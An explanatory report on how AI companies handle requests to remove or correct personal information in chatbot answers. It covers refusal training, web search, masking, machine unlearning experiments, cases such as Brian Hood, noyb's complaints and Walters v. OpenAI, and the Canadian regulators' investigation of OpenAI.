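To make a model refuse requests for private information about individuals, as OpenAI does, a developer typically trains it further on examples of such requests paired with suitable refusals. This training changes the model's weights and how it responds to such requests, but it doesn't remove the information from the model.

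Refusal training protects even people who have never heard of the right to erasure, because nobody has to file a request. It also lets the model use context, so a well-trained model could refuse to give out a dentist's home address and still tell a patient about the dentist's disciplinary record.

Training a model to refuse questions is less useful when the request to forget is contested. The English judge who ruled on two businessmen with old convictions ordered Google to delist reports about one of them and not the other, because of what each man had done since. Questions about the two men would look almost the same, so a model trained either to refuse or to answer questions about old convictions would treat both men alike. Stricter training would affect everyone who asks about anyone's past misconduct, including journalists and patients whose questions concern people who never objected.

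### Sending the model to the web

For people who ask for a correction, OpenAI can also nudge the model to search the web and use current public pages when a user asks about them. This makes the model rely less on its weights but removes nothing from them.

Searching the web seems to improve accuracy. OpenAI gave the regulators results for its 2025 model GPT-5-Thinking on a test that asks for biographies of notable people. The hallucination rate, which measures invented or wrong claims, was 1.0% with web browsing and 3.7% without. Search could help more with people the model knows less well, but there may also be fewer good pages about them. The regulators accepted that search helps users check an answer by letting them open its sources, but noted that ChatGPT does not always search.

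The method could easily make things worse for Dr M. The model's weights may hold little about her, but a search for her name will probably find the newspaper's reports. She benefits only if the search also finds the board's 2016 decision to reinstate her and the model includes it in its answer. That would resemble the CJEU's remedy of putting the latest outcome first.

A web search generally helps people who share a name, since pages about two different dentists, for example, give the model a better chance of telling them apart. Readers lose very little. The main drawback is for requesters who wanted the story to disappear, because a search doesn't really remove it.

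### Masking names before training

A company can also keep a person's information out of its next model. OpenAI told the regulators that it has developed an internal tool to detect and mask private information in web pages, licensed material and user conversations before training. When it grants a deletion request, it also filters the person's verified information out of future training runs.

The newspaper's report might then reach the model as an account of an unnamed dentist whom the board suspended for billing fraud. The model could still learn how boards punish fraud, so researchers lose less than if the developer deleted the whole report. The Belgian courts ordered something similar when they had *Le Soir* replace a name with an X, but here the newspaper's own text stays intact.

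Masking doesn't affect existing models, and it doesn't stop a new model from finding the report by search. And if the report still gives the town, the year and the name of the practice, readers who know the town will know who the dentist was, and a model may connect her with the episode too.

The side effects depend on how precisely the tool selects what to mask. Removing every instance of Dr M.'s name would also remove the novelist. If the tool masked the names of all private individuals, it would remove many who wanted credit for something, such as the bookkeeper or a nurse praised in a local paper. Zhavoronkov and colleagues' worry about people vanishing from models applies more directly to this kind of masking than to individual removal requests, because it affects people who never asked to be removed.

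OpenAI still keeps the raw, unmasked pages. It told the regulators that once it no longer needs a dataset for training or for reproducing its research, it restricts access to a small group of employees. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the federal regulator, accepted that this may be reasonable for data that OpenAI collects lawfully in future, provided, among other conditions, that people can still exercise their rights over that data. Quebec's regulator pointed out that, despite the new measures, Quebec law requires a company to destroy or anonymise personal information once it has served its purpose.

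### How unlearning works

None of these methods removes a fact from a model that has already learned it. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that such removal is not currently feasible, because each change to the weights during training depends on all the earlier changes and the company keeps no record of which text changed which weight.

Unlearning doesn't try to reverse those adjustments but makes new ones. The developer starts with two collections of text. The *forget set* contains what the model should lose, such as questions and answers about Dr M.'s suspension. The *retain set* contains what it should keep, perhaps including other facts about Dr M., facts about other dentists and some general text. Xu and colleagues give a typical objective, which in simplified notation is

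$$J(\vartheta) = \lambda_f L_f(\vartheta) + \lambda_r L_r(\vartheta) + \gamma\,\Omega(\vartheta,\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is the original weights and $\vartheta$ the new ones, and the developer looks for new weights that make $J$ small. The first term, $L_f$, falls as the model gets worse at the forget set. The second, $L_r$, measures its errors on the retain set. The third, $\Omega$, grows as the new weights or their behaviour move away from the original. The numbers $\lambda_f$, $\lambda_r$ and $\gamma$ set how much each term counts, so somebody has to decide how much damage to other knowledge to accept for more forgetting.

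The simplest version, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. If $\ell(x;\vartheta)$ is the model's prediction error on a text $x$, gradient ascent sets

$$L_f(\vartheta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\,\ell(x;\vartheta),$$

where $D_f$ is the forget set. Making this term small makes the error on the forget set large. Nothing in the formula limits how large the error may become, so the process can go on damaging the model long after it has stopped giving the unwanted answer. Gradient difference adds the retain term to counteract this. Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, treats the unwanted answers as ones to avoid and pushes less hard as the model moves away from them.

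The retain term protects only what the developer thought to include or what closely resembles it. A developer handling Dr M.'s request would think of Dr M., but probably not of the bookkeeper or a namesake in another country. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) examines the difficulty of unlearning when the forget set and the retain set describe the same people, so that the method has to tell two attributes of one person apart. In Dr M.'s case, it would have to remove the suspension but keep the fact that she is a dentist.

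The forget set can also be incomplete. Xu and colleagues note that a fact may come from training records nobody has identified. For example, the local newspaper's report may have reached the model through blogs, reposts and a trade magazine, each with its own wording.

### Is there anything to forget?

Before altering a model, a company should check whether the model has learned the fact. Staufer's WikiMem test offers a way to do this, and its detailed results give some idea of how often a model has not. Staufer tested five basic facts about each of 100 people with a strong web presence and 100 with a weak one: occupation, language, birthplace, sex or gender, and citizenship. A model had to rank the true value above 100 false ones under eleven different phrasings.

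By this strict standard, Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, had memorised 38.8% of the facts about the well-known people and 22.4% of those about the lesser-known people. Mistral Small 24B had memorised none of the five facts for 46 of the 100 lesser-known people. But when Staufer counted a fact as memorised if any of the phrasings worked, Llama's figure for the well-known people rose above 80% for every kind of fact.

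A looser standard is probably closer to the EDPB's test for whether a model contains personal data. But even the lesser-known people studied have entries in Wikidata, a public database, and many local dentists do not. For someone like Dr M., unlearning may damage the model without removing anything, because the chatbot was getting the story from the web.

### How completely do models forget?

Early tests of unlearning real people mostly used famous people. The 2024 RWKU benchmark used fill-in-the-blank, question-and-answer and other tests to measure whether models could lose facts about public figures. Staufer criticises the benchmark for covering a narrow range of facts and only high-profile people.

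*ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) tests whether a model that fails a direct question has really lost the fact. Maharjan and Liu tried to make two open-weight models, each with 8 billion weights, forget Elon Musk. They used a forget set of 300 questions and answers about him and a retain set of material about related people and general instructions. They then tested the models on neighbouring knowledge and on indirect multiple-choice questions about Musk that the original models had answered correctly.

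The table includes perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 5 is roughly equivalent to choosing among five equally likely tokens.

| Model and method | Indirect questions about Musk answered correctly | Neighbouring knowledge answered correctly | Perplexity in the general check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, original | 100% | 100% | 5.0 |
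| Qwen3, gradient ascent | 58.4% | 76.8% | 13.1 |
| Qwen3, gradient difference | 68.8% | 73.7% | 11.6 |
| Qwen3, NPO | 64.9% | 75.8% | 34.2 |
| Llama 3, original | 100% | 100% | 4.7 |
| Llama 3, gradient ascent | 38.9% | 48.4% | 57.5 |
| Llama 3, gradient difference | 40.0% | 52.0% | 27.2 |
| Llama 3, NPO | 35.0% | 36.5% | 82.3 |

Qwen3 still answered well over half of the indirect questions, and the reasoning it wrote before answering named Musk about nine times in ten. Llama 3 lost more of its information about him, but it also lost about half or more of the neighbouring knowledge. Maharjan and Liu conclude that Llama 3 lost the information about Musk mainly because of general damage to its weights from unlearning.

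They call the result an "illusion of forgetting", which fits some of their figures better than others. With gradient ascent and gradient difference, Qwen3's direct answers about Musk had hardly changed either. Their word overlap with the correct answers was 0.31 before unlearning, and 0.27 and 0.28 afterwards, so it was plain even from direct questions that the model had not forgotten him. The NPO result is stronger evidence of an illusion, because the overlap fell to 0.11, which would look like success on a direct test, but Qwen3 still got 64.9% of the indirect questions right.

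The experiment may also overstate the damage that a careful company would do. For each model, Maharjan and Liu chose the version that had forgotten the most among those with a general perplexity below 100. The original models had started at about 5. A company would not release a chatbot that had degraded that much. It would stop the unlearning sooner, and the model would probably retain more information about Musk.

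In a second set of runs, Maharjan and Liu applied NPO to other people in technology, sport and entertainment. These runs are more informative for Dr M., who is very unlike Musk. For the less famous people, the models no longer wrote the person's name in their reasoning but still answered 60–90% of the indirect questions correctly, which an audit that only searched for names would have missed.

*Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) offers a likely explanation. Further training may change how a model retrieves a fact without removing the fact. This is a particular problem when the target is a whole person, whose job, employer, town and colleagues are all connected in the model. That suggests Dr M. should ask to have one fact removed, not everything about her, though this requires separating that fact from all the others.

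### Who loses when a model unlearns

Qwen3's neighbouring knowledge fell from 100% to about 75% even though the retain set included related people. Gradient ascent, which has no retain term, did about as well as the two methods designed to protect other knowledge. For a contested request, "neighbouring knowledge" can mean other people's reputations and achievements, or facts that somebody relies on.

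An average score can hide this kind of loss. Suppose a developer tests an altered model on 1,000 questions, five of which concern Dr M.'s colleagues. If the alteration makes the model get all five wrong, the overall score drops by only half a percentage point. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) finds that damage can concentrate in retained examples that resemble the forgotten ones, because the model uses the same features for both. It therefore tests similar examples separately, and reports that a method that accounts for them reduced the damage in eleven experimental settings.

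*PreUnlearn* (2026) tries to predict the damage before anyone alters the model. It separates the intended loss, which in Dr M.'s case might be her suspension, from losses in the same domain, such as other dentists' disciplinary records, and losses in unrelated domains, such as the history of Portugal. A company that could reliably forecast the same-domain losses could consider them when deciding on the request.

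*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that unlearning can also damage a model's knowledge of people or things that seem unrelated to the request, because the model represents them in overlapping ways. The paper raises the possibility that someone could exploit this to harm a third party. A company that unlearned facts on demand would then have to check what else a request might affect, as well as whether the requester was entitled to it.

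Xu and colleagues propose a standard that takes such losses into account. In outline, an unlearning attempt passes only if

$$V \le \epsilon, \qquad Q \ge \eta, \qquad D \le \kappa,$$

where $V$ is the remaining influence of the target, $Q$ is the system's performance on what it should retain, and $D$ is how far it has changed on everything outside the target. The developer must set the three limits in advance, and the system must meet them in every test condition and at every later check. Namesakes and the bookkeeper belong in $D$, but they count only if someone writes test questions about them.

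Published scores can also overstate how well a method preserves a model's usefulness. *Forget What Comes Next* found that on TOFU, a benchmark built around invented authors, models unlearned with two methods, one of them NPO, scored higher on general usefulness than the original model. This happened because the methods trained on the retain set, and the usefulness test included questions from that set. A company that trained on its list of namesakes and then tested on the same list would get a similarly misleading result.

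*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) found that larger models kept more of their usefulness after unlearning, while forgetting roughly as much as smaller ones. Commercial chatbots are probably much larger than the models in *ShadowBench*, so they may lose less usefulness than Qwen3 or Llama 3 did. The paper's method also avoids some unnecessary damage by stopping as soon as enough of the unwanted predictions have weakened.

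A large number of requests could make the losses worse, however. Experiments usually remove one batch of information, but a company would face a constant stream of requests. Grasshoff and colleagues describe "catastrophic unlearning", in which performance may deteriorate exponentially as a developer removes more data. A few hundred careful removals could be harmless even if a few hundred thousand could ruin the model, and existing experiments don't establish how many it would take to cause problems. Grasshoff and colleagues also warn that unlearning can affect some groups of people more than others, which might conflict with the GDPR's principles of accuracy and fairness.

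### Starting again

Full retraining avoids the guesswork because the resulting model was never trained on the deleted text. Xu and colleagues define exact unlearning as producing the same distribution of possible models as retraining would, so matching a retrained model's answers to a list of test questions is not enough.

Even so, the side effects depend on what the developer deletes. If it removes the newspaper's reports entirely, the model also loses the bookkeeper's part in the story and the reports' information about billing rules. If it removes only Dr M.'s name, the result is the same as masking. The developer will still train the new model on any copies of the story it fails to find.

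Retraining a model for a single request would be too expensive, but developers regularly train new models anyway. A company could collect granted requests and apply them together the next time it trains a model from scratch, which would add little to the cost. Dr M. would have to wait, perhaps with a targeted block in the meantime. This seems the most sensible use of retraining, although it would usually miss the GDPR's deadline and would leave the old model unchanged for people who go on using it.

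### Facts that come back

A blocked or unlearned fact may resurface, because filters miss some answers and a model that seems to have forgotten something may still produce it later. Grasshoff and colleagues note that approximate unlearning can leave traces, that there is no standard way to verify it, and that it can create new privacy risks for the person.

Some models keep learning from new data, so each version depends on the ones before it, and removing a fact from one version may require changing all later versions. The removal also doesn't change copies that other firms have already adapted.

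Canada's federal regulator accepted that OpenAI's combination of tools now gives people an adequate way to request deletion, on the understanding that the company will keep working on cases where full deletion is not practical. For Dr M., an adequate result would mean that the chatbot no longer tells the story but still answers questions about her namesakes. The company would have to retest both whenever it changed the model, the filter or the search system, so someone would have to keep a list of questions about her billing fraud and go on asking them.

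## Should a false statement be handled differently from a true one?

The chatbot's story about Dr M. is true. If the story were a false claim that she had gone to prison for billing fraud, her patients would want it corrected as much as she would, and there would be no competing interest to balance against hers. A false statement should therefore be corrected, since readers lose nothing. But AI companies have often responded to false statements by limiting the chatbot's answers, which can also hide true information.

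### Four kinds of claim

When someone objects to a chatbot's claim about them, the claim may be invented, based on a mistaken source, out of date, or true and current.

| Kind of claim | Example | What the public record shows | Who loses if the chatbot drops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | "Dr M. went to prison" | No such sentence | Nobody |
| Wrong in the source | The newspaper overstated the sum she took, and the chatbot repeats it | The article supports the chatbot, but the board's decision supports her | Nobody if she is right; readers and the newspaper if she is wrong |
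| Out of date | "Dr M. is suspended" | The board reinstated her in 2016 | Nobody, if the chatbot gives her present status instead |
| True and current | "The board suspended Dr M. in 2012 for billing fraud and reinstated her in 2016" | The same | Patients, researchers and the newspaper |

A statement is current if it is still true, even if the event it describes is old. It is still true that the board suspended Dr M. in 2012, but "Dr M. is suspended" became false in 2016. The suspension's age may make it less relevant, which is a matter for the balancing test.

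If the model has invented something or missed a later event, the public record helps the person who complains. Dr M. can point to the board's 2016 decision, and the company can check that no report or court record mentions prison. She wants the record to stay available and the chatbot to follow it more closely.

A mistake in the source is harder to deal with, because the chatbot has repeated the newspaper accurately and the newspaper may stand by its story. The CJEU requires people who dispute a web page to show the search engine that the page's information is manifestly inaccurate. That rule would work reasonably well here, but badly for claims the chatbot invented, because the person would have to disprove a story that nobody reported. The company can look for a source itself, and if it finds none, it has no good reason to let the chatbot repeat the claim.

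A company has to search thoroughly before it concludes that a chatbot invented a claim. If companies handle invented claims faster than true ones, some people with embarrassing histories will say that the chatbot made them up. A quick search could miss the evidence, since the only report of a real suspension may be in a local archive behind a paywall.

### Brian Hood and the bribery scandal

In 2023 Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire, near Melbourne, heard from constituents that ChatGPT's answers described him as having served time for bribery (Fortune, 2023). Prosecutors had brought charges in a real scandal, over bribes that two subsidiaries of Australia's central bank paid to officials in four Asian countries between 1999 and 2004. But Hood was the whistleblower, according to Crikey. UTS (2024), an Australian university, notes that a court had commended his courage.

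Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a formal notice on 21 March 2023. It gave the company 28 days to fix the error, according to 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese overview of such disputes. Hood never sued. He told The Courier, an Australian newspaper, that cost was "a huge factor" and that he would otherwise have been happy to make it a test case.

About a month after Brian Hood threatened to sue, a Techdirt reader noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it had to write his name. The name was still blocked in December 2024. The block stopped the false story, but a voter asking about the mayor's past or a student writing about the scandal could no longer learn from ChatGPT that he had exposed the bribery. One accurate sentence about his role would have served them better than blocking his name, and it would have served Hood better too, since he had good reason to want people to know what he had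 done.

His case is probably part of a pattern. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* mentions a longtime court reporter whom ChatGPT described as a criminal, apparently because it confused him with the people in his articles. A model can learn that a name often appears near "bribery" or "prison" without learning how the person was involved. Whistleblowers, reporters, witnesses and victims are therefore at particular risk, and name blocks serve them especially badly because a block also hides their real role, which is usually to their credit.

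### The right to a correction

Two provisions of the GDPR deal with errors like these. Article 5(1)(d), the accuracy principle, requires a controller to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay. Article 16, the right to rectification, entitles people to have the controller correct inaccurate data about them and complete incomplete data, for example by adding a statement.

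The exceptions in Article 17(3), including the one for freedom of expression, apply to erasure but not to rectification. That makes sense, because the public rarely benefits from hearing a falsehood repeated as fact.

On 29 April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb tested these rights on a simple fact. Its *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024) describes a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. OpenAI refused to rectify or erase the date, saying that it could not correct the data and that it could not block the date without blocking everything else about him.

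The complaint has moved slowly. noyb's log of the case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, records that the Austrian regulator attempted a settlement in May 2024 and concluded in September that it could not decide the case alone. The Irish regulator passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's list of its cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, shows the complaint still pending in autumn 2026.

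noyb's second complaint concerned a much worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. It also correctly gave his home town and number of sons. noyb (2025) filed the complaint with Norway's regulator on 20 March, stating that OpenAI had sent Holmen only a template reply. The complaint asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, and suggested a fine. The Irish regulator now leads this case too, and noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026.

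Most of what ChatGPT wrote about Holmen was invented, but he did live in Trondheim. The true details made the false story more believable to anyone who knew him. They also show why a company has to assess each statement separately.

### Why companies suppress instead of correcting

According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation Report PIPA2026-IR-01* (2026), when OpenAI confirms an inaccuracy, it may try to fine-tune the model to correct it. If that isn't technically possible, it uses its blocklist. The Canadian regulators accepted that blocking may sometimes be the only workable alternative.

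Invented stories may be even harder to correct than wrong dates. The model may have made up a plausible story about a Norwegian it had little information about, without ever having learned the false claim that Holmen was a murderer. If so, there is no specific fact to correct, and training it not to call him a murderer might not stop it from accusing him of something else. A targeted block has the same weakness, because someone must specify which claims to block. Blocking the name altogether is therefore tempting for invented claims, which nobody wants to keep.

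Suppression also spares the company from having to establish the truth. It can block a date of birth if it knows the date is wrong, but it needs the right date to correct it. This is a reasonable excuse for not correcting a statement when the facts are in dispute, but a poor one in Hood's case, where a court had already described what he did.

OpenAI's 2024 reply to Schrems looks out of date now that the company has targeted blocks and can prompt the model to search the web, but the company still doesn't promise to correct anything. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated in August, says it will consider requests in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". Article 16 contains no such condition, though the accuracy principle's reference to reasonable steps might give a regulator some basis for allowing it.

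OpenAI and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada also disagreed about how accurate a chatbot needs to be. Canadian federal law requires personal information to be as accurate, complete and up to date as needed for its purpose. OpenAI said its purpose was to produce relevant text by predicting the next word. By that standard, almost any fluent sentence would be accurate enough. The regulators looked instead at what OpenAI allows people to do with ChatGPT, which includes asking for someone's biography and getting help with decisions about jobs. They reasoned that a mistake in the assessment of a housing application can do serious damage, while one in a wedding speech is harmless.

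Canadian regulators found that OpenAI had breached the accuracy rules in federal and Alberta law with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also found a breach of British Columbia's law where someone used an answer to make a decision about the person it described or passed it to another organisation. Quebec's regulator found no breach, because the province's accuracy duty applies only to decisions about a person and it had no evidence that ChatGPT had used false information to make one.

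### Walters v. OpenAI

American claimants usually have to rely on defamation law, which depends much more on what readers believed. In May 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT falsely wrote that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the group, and Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

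The court ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, for three independent reasons:

- **No defamatory meaning.** Riehl knew that ChatGPT invented things, had seen its warnings and worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. A reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact.
- **No fault.** Walters had not shown what a careful company would have done differently. He argued that releasing a chatbot known to make mistakes was negligent in itself, but the judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it was. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", roughly that OpenAI knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the risk, and he could not.
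- **No damages.** Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual harm. The ABA Journal adds that he could not get punitive damages because he had never asked for a correction or retraction.

The law professor Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks Walters's case was too weak to bring, and that we can therefore learn little from it about stronger cases. He also points out that if warnings are enough to defeat a claim, "this litigation genre is moot". Tedone (2026), a lawyer writing a year after the ruling, doubts that warnings will remain as effective as people come to trust chatbots more. That seems right, because readers have less reason to suspect false answers as they become rarer.

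報新聞 had found no report of an appeal by 15 November 2026. Newer cases involve different facts. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, who says Google's Bard chatbot spread false sexual assault accusations against him. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), she called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law" but applied ordinary precedents at this early stage. A Minnesota solar company is suing Google over an AI summary that said the state's attorney general was suing the company. A federal court returned that case to state court in January 2026 without considering whether the summary was defamatory.

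Defamation law would probably help Holmen even less than it helped Walters. *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI saying ChatGPT falsely accused him* (Smith, 2025) reports a lawyer's view that ChatGPT had communicated the story only to Holmen. Under the GDPR's accuracy principle, however, he doesn't have to show that anyone else read it or that it caused him a loss. A warning may not protect the company either. The group noyb argues that a disclaimer cannot override a legal duty, and the Canadian regulators found that ChatGPT's warning in small grey type at the bottom of the page was inadequate.

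### Does web search fix false answers?

ChatGPT no longer produces the false murder story about Holmen. According to heise online, noyb believes this is because the chatbot now searches the web for his name, and that the data behind the false answer may still be in the model. Web search also seems the natural way to correct outdated claims.

OpenAI's published tests suggest that models need this help. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people answered without searching, the models' accuracy ranged from 15.5% to 70% and averaged 41%. The score counts only correct answers, so the other 59% includes responses that gave no answer as well as false ones. The comparison did not include GPT-5.

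OpenAI reported that GPT-5-Thinking made at most a fifth as many factual errors as its earlier model o3 on tests of longer answers, with or without search.

Even the model's 1.0% error rate on biographies with search (3.7% without) is less reassuring than it sounds, because the test checks each claim separately. If errors are independent and occur at a rate $e$ per claim, the chance that a biography with $n$ claims contains at least one is

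$$1-(1-e)^n.$$

A biography with 30 claims would have about a 26% chance of containing at least one error with search and a 68% chance without. Errors may well cluster in a few bad biographies, which would lower both figures. Most errors are trivial compared with an invented murder, but the benchmark counts a wrong graduation year the same way. It also covers notable people, about whom there is plenty of information on the web. None of these figures measures how often a chatbot falsely accuses a private person of a crime.

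Citations don't guarantee that an answer is right. In 2023 ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal about the law professor Jonathan Turley and supported it with fake news references. Clayton Utz's *It's not a lie, says generative AI* reports that Microsoft's Bing, which could search, repeated the accusation when asked the same question and cited as proof Turley's own article about being falsely accused. Newer models should make that mistake less often, but a link still doesn't protect a reader who doesn't open it.

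Search may make matters worse when the source is wrong, because the chatbot then repeats the error and attributes it to a newspaper. Search also exposes more personal information. In the Canadian regulators' tests, GPT-4 with browsing disclosed more of it than GPT-3.5 did without browsing. If someone complains about one false sentence and the chatbot starts using search, it may give users a well-sourced profile of that person.

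### When a true answer misleads

Accuracy tests like these check only the claims in an answer, not what it leaves out. A biography of Dr M. that left out either her suspension or her reinstatement could still get a perfect score.

Leaving out how a case ended usually hurts the person involved. If a chatbot reports an arrest but not the acquittal, every word may be true, but readers will still suspect the person was guilty. Article 16 gives people the right to have incomplete data completed, which fits this problem well. Dr M. could use it to demand that the chatbot mention her reinstatement whenever it mentions her suspension. Nobody else would lose anything, and patients would get a better answer.

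If a chatbot mentioned a doctor's reinstatement but not her suspension, patients would wonder why she had needed reinstating. A filter that hid the suspension would therefore have to hide the reinstatement too, leaving only the fact that she is now in good standing. That is enough for a patient who wants to know whether she can legally practise, but not for one who asks about past trouble with the board.

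To decide whether an omission is misleading, a company has to consider the user's question as well as the withheld fact. Canadian law similarly ties how complete information must be to the purpose it is used for. A patient choosing a dentist arguably needs a more complete answer than one looking for the dentist's phone number.

But the right to rectification belongs only to the person the data is about. Dr M. can complain about an answer that leaves out her reinstatement, but a patient has no such right to complain about one that leaves out Dr M.'s suspension. A company that reviews its answers only when someone invokes a right will mostly correct omissions that make people look worse, because it will rarely hear about those that make them look better.

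Hiding a true claim can also make it harder to correct a false one. Suppose a chatbot confuses the people in Dr M.'s case, as ChatGPT did with Hood, and says that the bookkeeper committed the fraud. The best correction is that she reported her employer for it. If the company that runs the chatbot has already agreed to withhold the story of Dr M.'s fraud, the chatbot can stop accusing the bookkeeper, but it can't explain that she reported the fraud.

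## How do AI companies decide removal requests today?

Dr M.'s request goes first to the company that runs the chatbot, and a regulator or court will look at it only if she challenges the company's answer. Of the five developers compared below, OpenAI has published the most about how it decides, and four Canadian privacy regulators have questioned the company about that process.

### Filing a request with OpenAI

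Anyone can ask OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving out information about them that is "inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant, or no longer appropriate", which closely follows the language of *Google Spain*. A lawyer or other representative can file the request, but OpenAI may ask for proof of their authority. Dr M. would choose "Remove personal data from ChatGPT responses" in the company's Privacy Portal and supply:

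- the personal details that appear in ChatGPT's answers;
- links to the chats where they appear;
- detailed reasons for removing them;
- proof of identity, such as a government-issued ID;
- an email address.

Supplying the links may be the hardest part, because Dr M. has to get ChatGPT to mention her suspension or find a patient who will share a chat in which it did. OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its fellow regulators that it assesses a request only after confirming that the model produces the information. If ChatGPT mentions the suspension to only one patient in twenty, it may not mention it to Dr M. or to the person checking her request.

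The dentist can't easily find out in advance what OpenAI holds about her either. The company told the regulators that it gives people access to training data only if it can tie the data to them, for example through an email address or phone number. Otherwise it tells them only whether their name appears. A newspaper report about her suspension is unlikely to include her email address, so she would probably learn only that her name appears.

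If Dr M. disputes a fact, she has to provide the evidence, because OpenAI says it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". The CJEU has a similar rule for search engines, and both rules work badly for claims that ChatGPT invented.

OpenAI can then ask for more information, grant the request or refuse it. OpenAI tells people they can complain to their data protection authority, but its guidance doesn't mention an internal appeal or a step at which the newspaper, a patient or the bookkeeper could comment.

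### OpenAI's nine factors

OpenAI says it weighs privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest, and lists nine factors it may consider. The last column of the table shows how each might affect Dr M.

| Factor | What OpenAI considers | Effect on Dr M.'s request |
|---|---|---|
| Role in public life | Whether the person has a public or professional role, and whether the information relates to it | Against her: it concerns her work |
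| Accuracy | Whether the information is wrong, misleading or missing important context | Against her, if the answer mentions her reinstatement |
| Ongoing relevance | How old it is and whether circumstances have changed | For her |
| Sensitivity | Whether it concerns matters such as health or religion | Little help |
| Public interest | Whether it informs public debate or helps users assess someone's conduct or professional services | Against her |
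| Impact on the person | Unfair or continuing effects on private life, safety or opportunities | For her, if she can show them |
| Official sources | Whether it comes from a public authority, and whether access is still necessary | Mixed: the board suspended her, then reinstated her |
| Convictions, allegations or misconduct | Outcome, age and continuing relevance | Mixed |
| Children | Whether the person was a child at the time | Does not apply |

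OpenAI says that no single factor is decisive, but also that one heavily weighted factor may outweigh several others, so counting the factors on each side doesn't settle a request. Two reviewers could both follow the list and still disagree about Dr M.'s request. One could refuse it because patients need to assess her services, and the other could grant it because fourteen years have passed without a repeat. The factors probably favor refusal overall, since the list's reference to professional services describes her patients' interest almost exactly.

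Most of the factors on OpenAI's list come from search engine delisting. Regulators' criteria for delisting also cover the person's public role, whether the information concerns their private or working life, accuracy, old offences and childhood. But OpenAI's list differs from the law on search engines in three ways that matter for contested requests.

One improvement is that OpenAI considers whether an answer omits important context, such as Dr M.'s reinstatement. This criterion suits a system that writes its own summaries.

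The list also gives falsehood and sensitivity less weight than the law requires of search engines. A search engine must delist a page if the person shows that it is manifestly inaccurate, whereas OpenAI says only that clearly incorrect information "may weigh in favour of removal". Under *GC and Others*, a search engine can generally keep a link to sensitive data against the person's wishes only if the link is strictly necessary for freedom of information, but OpenAI treats sensitivity as one factor among nine. A reviewer following the list could therefore keep a dentist's addiction in ChatGPT's answers on weaker grounds than Google would need to keep a link to it.

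Finally, a removal can also hide other information, which is seldom a problem for search engines, and the list has no factor for this. OpenAI does consider shared names, but the published factors include no preference for a smaller removal over a larger one.

### Wikipedia as a test of public status

According to the report by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and three provincial regulators, OpenAI decides whether someone is a public figure by how visible they are online, and usually treats a Wikipedia page as evidence of this. If it decides someone is a public figure, it may refuse to remove information about them. It tends to favour access when the information is part of the person's public "persona", for example because they have been vocal about the subject.

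The regulators said they did not have enough evidence to judge whether this process was effective or appropriate. OpenAI does not list Wikipedia among its published factors, so its reviewers may have since stopped relying on Wikipedia.

Checking whether someone has a Wikipedia page has some merit as a first step. It takes seconds, every reviewer gets the same result, and most people with a page probably are public figures in some sense. However, contested requests often come from people whose fame is a poor guide to the public interest in their information.

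Suppose a town's planning officer approved permits for a relative's building company, and the local newspaper reported it. The officer has no Wikipedia page, so he would count as a private person under OpenAI's test, even though residents have good reason to know how he used his position. The published factor on public life gives a better answer because it is based on his role and whether the information relates to it.

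A reviewer could make the opposite mistake with a woman who has a page only because someone kidnapped her as a child. The page reflects how much attention the crime received, which she didn't choose or control. The persona rule might help her if she has never spoken about the kidnapping. But if she later campaigned for better police searches, the reviewer could decide that the whole kidnapping had become part of her persona. It would be fairer to keep her campaign in ChatGPT's answers and let her remove details of what the kidnapper did to her.

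Dr M. has no Wikipedia page either, so the test would initially treat her as a private individual. But her patients' interest does not depend on her fame. The English businessman NT1 lost his case against Google because people might still do business with him, and a test based on Wikipedia would not capture that reason.

The rule could also encourage manipulation. Volunteers create and delete Wikipedia pages, so a politician's ally could push to have the politician's page deleted before the politician files a request, or an enemy could write a page about someone obscure. OpenAI would then be relying on the outcome of a dispute between Wikipedia editors over a different question.

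For some groups, a general rule works better than judging individual requests. OpenAI promised the regulators that within six months it would test a measure to protect children who are not public figures themselves but have one in the family. ChatGPT would refuse to give their names or dates of birth, even if a current web page contained them. No parent would have to file a request, and hardly any legitimate user would lose anything.

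### What the Canadian regulators concluded

Canada's federal privacy office opened its investigation in April 2023 after a complaint that OpenAI had used someone's personal information without consent. Privacy regulators from Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined the following month. Together, the four offices interviewed OpenAI employees, studied the company's written submissions and tested ChatGPT between November 2023 and May 2024. They also considered measures that OpenAI introduced for later models.

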